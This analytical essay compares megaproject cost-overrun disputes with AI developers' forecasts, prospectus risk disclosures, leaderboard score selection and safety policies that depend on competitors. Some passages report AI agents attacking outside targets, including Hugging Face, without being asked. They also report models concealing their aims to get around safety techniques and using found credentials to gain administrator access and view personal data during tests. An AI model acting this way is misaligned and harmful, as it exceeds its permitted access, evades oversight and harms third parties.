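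Some critics would measure cost overruns from the budget at the time of the construction contract rather than from the earlier decision to build. This would produce smaller overruns, because estimates usually become more accurate as engineers settle the design. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is the right one for judging builders, but judging whether a parliament was well informed when it approved a railway requires the figure it had at the time.

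Projects also change after approval. Planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so some of the extra money paid for additions to the project. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports Flyvbjerg's reply that planners underestimate such changes in project after project and ought to expect them. The 2002 study had also described "salami tactics", in which promoters leave out safety or environmental work at first and add it gradually. A change in scope could therefore be an innocent explanation for an overrun or a promoter's way of hiding the true cost. Telling which requires knowing what the planners foresaw when they made the estimate.

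Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's complaint about a false choice is the strongest of the three. Honest people can misjudge a complicated project for reasons other than inexperience or optimism, and in the 2002 study Flyvbjerg and colleagues inferred deceit too quickly after rejecting a few kinds of error. By 2018 they attributed overruns to both psychological and political biases, although in 2002 they had rejected optimism as a primary cause.

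The two sides also disagreed about how common overruns are. Forster reported that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an analysis of 836 Australian transport projects, of which 66% came in on or under budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that Love's own earlier study had found overruns in 95% of projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui thought a representative sample would need 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that 258 were enough because the results were statistically significant. Statistical significance addresses the risk of a chance result, but not the separate worry that projects with surviving records may differ from the rest.

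### Overruns without liars

Eliasson and Fosgerau used a simulation to test how large the cost overruns from project selection alone could be. They took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors, with no dishonesty or optimism built in, and picked the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. On average, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% more when it was 50%. Studies of real projects report average overruns of between zero and 50%.

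Eliasson and Fosgerau noted that their result does not rule out deceit, and they accepted that there is substantial evidence of it.

Selection explains the rail passenger forecasts less well. In a stricter version of the simulation, with errors of 40% and only one proposal in ten succeeding, the average benefit forecast was almost 30% too high. The real passenger forecasts were 65% or 106% too high, depending on whether the two German railways are included. A lower success rate or larger errors would narrow the gap, but of the patterns in these studies, this one leaves the most room for bias or deceit as an explanation.

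More recent Swedish data explain much of the disagreement over baselines. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average before the government gave the final go-ahead, but by only 4% to 7% afterwards. Whether Swedish estimates look good or terrible therefore depends on whether a researcher starts from the go-ahead or the first plan. A minority of projects with enormous increases pulled up the average before the go-ahead, when estimates for half the projects rose by 20% or less.

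The Swedish government can cancel a project at several stages but rarely does, so in practice it commits itself when the project enters the plan, while the cost is still a rough guess. After that, landowners and municipalities can demand extras in return for their cooperation, and managers care more about finishing than about saving money. Costs can then rise even if the first estimate was honest. Outside promoters of a railway have a reason to understate its cost, but Eliasson saw no such reason for the Swedish Transport Administration, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects.

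Eliasson also argued that the cause of a low first estimate matters little, since the remedy in every case is to keep checking and to cancel projects that become too expensive. That may be good advice for a ministry that can cancel projects, but people who can only decide whether to believe a forecaster still need to know the cause. They should correct an honest forecaster's estimate for noisy data, but dishonesty is a reason to be suspicious of everything else a forecaster publishes.

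### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things, though few of the differences are easy to observe.

| Evidence | Selection alone | Optimism bias | Strategic misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates beside published ones | The same | The same | Private ones less favourable |
| All proposals, including those that lost | Accurate on average | Too favourable | Too favourable |
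| Fiercer competition for funds | Larger errors | Little change | Larger errors |
| Heavier penalties for false forecasts | Little change | Little change | Smaller errors |

Knowing what losing proposals would have cost would do much to explain cost overruns, but those projects are not built. Competition is easier to observe. Rail projects usually compete harder for funding than road projects, and their overruns are more than twice as large. This counts against optimism as the whole explanation, unless rail planners are more optimistic than road planners or railways are harder to build. But the comparison cannot show whether overruns come from lying about costs or from selecting projects whose costs were underestimated, because stronger competition increases both the reward for lying and the effect of selection.

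Internal documents are the best evidence of misrepresentation, followed by testimony from people who wrote the forecasts. A second estimate by someone with no stake in the project also helps, which is one reason defence ministries employ cost-estimating offices. If a promoter and an outsider make their estimates from the same information before anyone chooses a winner, and the promoter's figure is much lower, selection can't explain the difference.

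### Buying in

Defence contractors have an unusually clear motive to give low estimates. They can bid less than they expect a job to cost, in the hope of recovering the money through later changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on orders. American procurement rules call this "buying in" and direct officials to guard against it.

Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion developing an aircraft but offers to do it for $800 million. It wins the contract, and the rival design is abandoned. The air force now has only one possible supplier, so the company adds $2 million to the price of each of 150 aircraft, gaining $300 million after giving up $200 million. If the contract reimburses costs, the company may not even lose the $200 million. The officials in charge of the programme may also welcome the low bid, because a cheaper aircraft is easier to fit into the defence budget.

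American weapons programmes tend to cost more than planned. *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (2006), by Mark Arena and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found that, after adjustment for inflation and changes in the number of weapons, costs grew by an average of 46% from the start of full development but by only 16% from the approval of production. The choice of baseline matters as much here as in Sweden. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed several hundred projects outside transport and judged that weapons and other large projects were at least as prone to low estimates as railways and roads.

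Cost growth does not prove buying in, for the same reasons that apply to railways. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, at about $141 billion, 81% above its 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from launch sites and other ground facilities rather than the missile. American law requires the Pentagon to end a programme whose costs have grown that much unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue, and the Pentagon certified Sentinel. A contractor that expects the Pentagon to continue a programme despite such cost growth has less to fear from bidding low, whether or not Sentinel's contractor did so.

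### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer's position resembles a megaproject promoter's in several ways.

| | Megaproject or weapon | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | City, transport agency or contractor | The company that trains the model |
| Approver | Parliament, ministry or voters | Investors, customers and regulators |
| Forecast | Cost, completion date, number of users | Date of a future ability, present capability, level of risk |
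| Payoff | Permission and money to build | Capital, sales, staff and favourable rules |
| Date of reckoning | Final accounts and first year of use | A stated date, if there is one |

The argument over baselines applies almost unchanged to AI forecasts. Suppose a developer announces in 2024 that an ability will arrive in 2026, moves the date to 2027 a year later, and then moves it to 2028, when the ability arrives. Its last forecast was correct, but investors who put in money in 2024 relied on one that was two years off. Anyone checking a developer's record should use the forecast people had when they committed themselves, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues did, rather than the latest revision.

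A developer's forecasts have no single decision to measure from, unlike those for a railway, which a government approves once. A developer raises money in rounds, signs up customers every day and deals with many governments, each of which may rely on a different statement. A promoter who needs only one approval has less reason to protect its credibility afterwards than a developer that will ask the same investors for more money next year. That reason weakens if the investors have already put in so much that they feel unable to stop, much as the Swedish government seldom abandons a railway.

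The outcomes of AI forecasts are vaguer than those of tunnel forecasts. Accountants can total a tunnel's cost and its operator can count the trains, but nobody can audit the arrival of AGI or a rating of "low" risk in that way. Tunnel promoters also have a fairly constant interest in forecasting low costs and high demand, whereas AI developers have conflicting incentives, which makes it harder to recognise errors that favour their interests.

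The biggest difficulty in testing AI developers' timelines statistically is the small number of cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and critics could still reasonably ask whether the sample was representative. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and their forecasting errors tend to be correlated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also acknowledged that suitable past projects are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Such a test would therefore have far less power than the transport studies, and even those could not separate lying from selection without planners' testimony.

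## Raising money: short timelines and the prospectus

A frontier AI developer needs investors to keep funding chips, buildings and electricity, sometimes for years before its products make a profit. How much they invest depends partly on how soon they expect the technology to pay off, so the developer has an obvious reason to publish short timelines. Several developers also talked about disaster in the autumn of 2026, but it is less clear whether doing so helps a developer raise money.

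### What a nearer date is worth

Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion when it builds AI that can do most office work, and must spend $50 billion a year until then. Its investors want a return of 20% a year. At that rate, the company is worth about $473 billion today if the breakthrough is three years away, $169 billion if it is six years away, and less than nothing if it is ten years away, because the present value of the spending would then exceed the present value of the $1 trillion.

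Moving the date from six years to five adds about $84 billion, or $7 billion a month. In the shading formula, b could be that large if investors believed everything the company told them. The same arithmetic also affects which honest founders get funded, because one who expects the breakthrough in three years can raise money that one who expects it in ten cannot.

By late 2026, part of this example no longer applied to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put its commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion and noted that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. A company in this position can pay its current bills, but it still needs shareholders and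 lenders to expect rapid growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower progress.

The commitments are also some evidence of what Anthropic's managers privately believe, because signing such contracts would be reckless if they published short timelines but expected slow progress. Mills reports that Anthropic admitted to having underestimated its computing needs in the past, whereas critics would expect a company that exaggerates to overestimate them. The evidence is limited because demand for computing power is not the same as the arrival of AGI, and because shareholders would bear much of the loss if the managers were wrong.

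### Taylor's charge and the replies

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued early and bluntly in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that short timelines spread because they attract money. A proposal that promises more looks more worth funding, so organisations have a reason to promise more than they can deliver. Fear of a rival also attracts money. During the Cold War, American officials used an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union to justify building more missiles, and Taylor thought a supposed gap in AI could serve a similar purpose.

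Taylor also objected to secrecy. Some researchers thought it dangerous to discuss in public why AI might arrive soon, because the discussion could help someone build it. But if they keep their reasons private, outsiders can't check them.

One reader objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that we can tell Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme without knowing how aware he was of lying, and that such schemes often work by keeping things unconscious. Taylor's charge therefore covers distorted beliefs as well as deliberately slanted statements.

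The same reader agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another reader replied that nonprofits and academics might have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice, which is worth more when the technology is frightening. If so, they are not fully disinterested either, though a think tank has far less to gain from a false timeline than a company seeking billions of dollars.

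Other critics complained that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. One critic reported that most AI researchers in 2019 thought AGI was distant, and that many feared losing credibility and funding if a wave of hype collapsed. Researchers who had lived through earlier collapses, known as AI winters, had a financial reason to sound cautious. Financial incentives can therefore shorten or lengthen forecasters' timelines, depending on whether they are trying to raise a large sum now or protect a smaller amount of future funding.

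One participant, who had expected a crash in 2019, returned to the discussion six years later and now thought AI's boosters had been right about the direction "whatever their incentives", because people had underrated the technology. Taylor's account of the incentives may still be correct. But explaining why people make a claim does not show that the claim is false, and anyone who in 2019 had pushed their own forecast to a later date to cancel out the boosters' bias could have made it less accurate.

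### A contract that turned on AGI

Claims about AGI usually bring in money only by changing what investors believe, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied money to them directly. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more later in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system.

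This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology from its largest investor. Microsoft had the opposite interest. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. That is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, although judging whether a system could earn that much still requires a forecast.

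In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI could still gain from a declaration, because the panel's verification would end its revenue sharing with Microsoft. Verification would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

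The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far OpenAI's technology had advanced, including whether it had reached AGI.

OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, although for years it might have profited from doing so. That counts against the simplest theory, that a company will claim whatever makes it money. A disputed declaration could have led to a legal fight with the company that supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, so the penalty for a premature claim was unusually high. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that AGI is close faces no comparable penalty.

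### Does danger sell shares?

In September 2026, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of using talk of doom for their own benefit. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) reported his argument that the warnings could serve the companies' competitive interests and help them sell shares. The companies could benefit competitively from regulation that would burden smaller rivals. The warnings could help sell shares if investors treat danger as a sign of capability and assume that AI able to kill everyone could also do a company's office work.

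Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, made a similar case from the timing of events at Anthropic, and called the company's warnings its marketing department. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI developers sincerely thought AI might kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Anthropic published a report on criminal and military misuse of its models. Then, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down.

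Coxon's resignation fits this theory badly. Coxon accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. People who sacrifice that much money are probably sincere, but their estimates may still be wrong. They are also a selected group, since employees who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it.

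*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects these cases along with evidence from people who never worked at an AI company. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, put the risk of extinction at between 10% and 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

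Alexander also traced Amodei's own warnings back to 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with other researchers. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about how to get competing developers to cooperate on safety.

The share sale could still have affected when and how loudly Amodei expressed these fears in 2026. Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that companies invented the danger, but Burry's accusation holds even if they only make use of it. The timing also has another explanation. On August 26, about two weeks before the essay, METR published its investigation of an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons for writing. The other was that AI had begun to speed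 up its own development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's call around the time OpenAI shelved its plan to list in 2026. OpenAI still needed private investors, so Altman had something to gain, but not from a public share sale that autumn. Talk of safety also may not raise a share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to value the shares less.

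The State of AI, an industry website, acknowledged that "doom talk" had been good for Anthropic but doubted that Coxon's resignation was a stunt. Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of Burry's theory. If warning of danger helps sell shares, the warnings should be at least as vivid there as in the chief executive's essays.

### One company, three audiences

In 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, an essay by its chief executive and a prospectus within 73 days. All three discussed the possibility of catastrophe, and each addressed different readers.

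| | Risk report, August 14 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 12 | Prospectus, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Researchers, evaluators and officials | The public, governments and rival developers | Investors |
| Catastrophe | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is "low" | A more capable swarm could cause "catastrophic damage" | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
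| Probability | Verbal ratings such as "very unlikely" | None attached to the main warning | None in the main press accounts |
| Plans | No release of the strongest internal model | Outside evaluators now, slower progress by agreement | Outside evaluators, no slowdown alone, AI that improves AI |

The August risk report runs to 186 pages. Two of the four kinds of danger it covers received worse ratings than before, but none rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day. Anthropic expressed its main claims in phrases, calling unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it did exist. The company had no plans to release Model 2. The report also looked ahead and made recommendations for the whole industry, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic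 Risk Report*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sounded far more urgent. Amodei wrote that since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. The essay's most specific forecast was the six-to-12-month warning, mentioned earlier, about a swarm of agents. Amodei described this forecast as a worry and put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability. Amodei opened the essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The essay therefore gave investors reasons to expect both enormous benefits and serious danger soon.

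Amodei committed Anthropic to one step immediately, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's models and practices. The other two steps required agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Anthropic's lawyers were preparing the prospectus around the time the essay came out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the planned warning on September 29, 17 days after the essay, so news that broke in October can't explain much of the difference between the essay and the prospectus.

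In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to Nolan, the company acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that losses from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. Four of its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.

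### Extreme or played down

Journalists mostly thought these warnings extraordinary. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings and counted 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. Much of this text covers ordinary business matters, such as staff, customers and chip supply, so the word count is a poor measure of how seriously the company treats extinction.

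Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about risks to people other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

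Both readings can be right, because Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with what its own staff say elsewhere. Neither Mills nor Ortutay reports any figure from the filing like Hubinger's estimate or Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

Before the filing appeared, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory trouble, damaged reputation and legal liability. This was only partly right, because the filing does mention "existential risks to humanity", which is probably as plain as securities lawyers will get. But where Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, the consequences it listed were safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". Investors have good reason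 to want that information, but anyone who thinks such an incident might kill them has more reason to worry about that than about harm to the business.

Anthropic put its most urgent warning in a policy essay and used more conventional language in the document that offered the shares, which is some evidence against Burry's theory. Investors read essays too, and a company that wanted to impress them with its power could let its chief executive do so in an essay. But the difference fits at least as well with a company that worries about frightening investors.

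### What the differences can show

Some of the apparent contradictions disappear when each statement's scope is clear. The August rating covered Anthropic's own models up to July 15. Amodei's 10% to 25% covers AI from every developer over an unstated period. Suppose that a "low" risk means a 0.5% chance each year that one developer's models cause a catastrophe, and that four developers run the same risk independently for ten years. The chance that at least one catastrophe happens is then:

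1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

A company could honestly publish "low" in one document while its chief executive said 18% in another. A reader who saw only the first document would still have a poor idea of what the company expected.

The botnet warning is also compatible with the August rating, because Amodei was describing a future swarm more capable than the one in the OpenAI incident. The company's refusal to slow down alone predates the prospectus, since Amodei had already made most of the plan depend on agreement with others.

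Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, are harder to reconcile. Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus six weeks later that it was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. A company may sincerely want a limit on everyone and still race until there is one. Even so, readers of the essay would learn that Anthropic had grave doubts about a method that the prospectus presented as essential to the company's future.

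Amodei's tone also varied between audiences outside these documents. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, wrote that Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to answering was to call the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". A 10% to 25% chance that humanity is destroyed would strike most people as very high. Soares is a longstanding critic of the race to build superintelligence and chose the clip to make a point, but the two answers still differ.

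Amodei's November essay offers a partial defence. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small". On that view, a single probability of doom is misleading because the probability depends on what people decide to do. A forecaster can handle this by giving two figures, one for good choices and one for bad. Without them, readers can easily mistake "very small", a claim about what is possible, for a prediction.

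This comparison is a version of the fourth test for shading, which looks for different statements to different audiences. The three documents differ more in emphasis than in fact. All three were public, so Anthropic had to expect that someone would read them together. Shading that depends on keeping audiences apart would be more likely to appear in private presentations to investors. We also cannot check the other two documents against the prospectus as a record of what the company truly believed. The law gives a company more reason to fear omitting a risk than exaggerating one, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the regulator has not judged its accuracy. Measuring P − B would require a dated internal estimate of the risk, written before anyone decided what to publish.

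### OpenAI and SpaceX

Nobody can yet repeat the comparison for OpenAI, because it filed its draft prospectus confidentially and then postponed its listing. In June, Axios had expected the prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares, which would have let investors compare the two companies.

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Risk factors filled 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, a much smaller share than in Anthropic's. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, so it would naturally devote fewer pages to AI even if it were just as worried about it as Anthropic. One of its warnings about xAI's Grok was that an "Unhinged" voice mode might harm the company's reputation or spread misinformation.

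SpaceX's prospectus and Musk's public remarks are also hard to compare because SpaceX prepared the filing months before Musk responded to Amodei. The OpenAI incident and the summer's rapid progress could have changed an honest person's mind in between. xAI's published risk management framework describes how the company intends to handle dangers, but not how large it believes they are, so there is no xAI rating to compare with either the prospectus or Musk's remarks.

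## Competition between developers: capability claims and safety conditions

Investors, customers and prospective staff judge a developer partly by how its models compare with its rivals' models. A small lead can bring in a lot of money, so developers have a reason to make their models look slightly better than they are. Rivalry also affects what developers promise about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies that make their precautions depend partly on what competitors do.

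### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) observed that these scores were influencing how people valued billions of dollars of investment.

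In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests and found that an unannounced policy let a few companies enter many versions of a model anonymously, look at the scores and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The startup Reka had one private version, and academic laboratories had none.

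Picking the best of several scores inflates the result for the same reason that the lowest of several honest bids tends to be too low. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in the Arena twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a developer free to discard the lower score would still have gained from the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

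It is less clear how much a company could gain from 27 versions. The researchers report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Luck alone would probably produce a smaller gain. If the margins of error in their experiment are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Further votes after release would gradually remove that error, but not a real difference between versions, such as a style of answer that Arena voters happen to like.

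Entering more versions also gives a developer more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer can therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better at anything else.

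The study shows that Meta tested 27 versions and that the Arena let companies withhold scores, but the researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell how much Llama 4's published score benefited. Meta's motive is also an inference. Developers often finish training with several good candidates, and public voting is a sensible way to choose one. The winning score would be inflated even if nobody at Meta had thought about publicity. The researchers also warned that the version on the leaderboard might not be the one customers could use, citing press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick.

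OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, than an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, got by running the test himself. Reiter (2025) concluded that OpenAI had "gamed" the test to make o1 look better, while allowing that the company's changes to the test might be justified. Cuadron's result is a good reason not to compare OpenAI's figure with other companies' scores, but it doesn't show why OpenAI changed the test.

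Several researchers on the Arena study had an interest in its findings because they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the research after noticing that the Arena seemed to show their model to voters too rarely. They disclosed this, and their experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements. It also disputed some of their figures, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement may come from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, for a total of 38.6%. The dispute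 is about who gets the data, not whether choosing the best score inflates the result.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each company could test at once, perhaps to three. Forecasters have since relied more on time horizons, which METR measures and publishes itself. This makes it harder for a developer to run a test many times and announce the best result, although developers still decide which unreleased models METR can examine.

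### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A developer's safety policy sets out which precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a model that crosses one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it may then make the change only if:

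- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Under a less conspicuous part of the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

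OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but was still using it in September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. That document's rule for accepting risk does not mention competitors.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser condition. The company may release a model capable enough for serious criminal misuse, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging this, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few protections, it reasons that the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It may also accept its security against theft as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.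 Unlike OpenAI's clause, this rule does not require the company to do better than the rival or announce that it relied on the comparison. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Anthropic used to promise more. Under earlier versions of its policy, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. They also depend on its competitors:

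| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
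| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. They also don't apply if Anthropic doesn't know whether one is, because the first requires "clear evidence" about competitors and the second "strong evidence". Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause without being bound to, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so in other circumstances.

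### What the clauses reward

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if it finds that a rival has been reckless, and Google DeepMind's lets it do so if it finds that its own model adds little risk. Anthropic's promises lapse if a single serious competitor is careless and close behind. Each company therefore has a reason to judge its rivals' safety harshly, and outsiders would struggle to check its conclusions. A rival could object, but proving its point might require revealing security details that would help attackers.

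A true claim about added risk can still mislead. Suppose two developers have equally capable, poorly safeguarded models. With one of these models on the market, the chance that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe is 2% a year. Releasing the second raises it only to 2.1%, because nearly everyone who would misuse the second could already misuse the first. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds 0.1 percentage points if the other's is already available, yet the total risk is 2.1%. Good safeguards at both companies might cut the total to 0.1%, but safeguards at only one would barely reduce it.

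Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its small share of that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the risk report.

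Anthropic also has conflicting incentives in how it describes its position relative to competitors. Its sales staff want customers to believe it is far ahead, but under its safety policy a clear lead in highly capable models would require it to wait. Comparing the lead Anthropic claims in a sales presentation with the lead it claims in a risk report from the same month would be a good test of whether it adjusts its claims to suit the audience.

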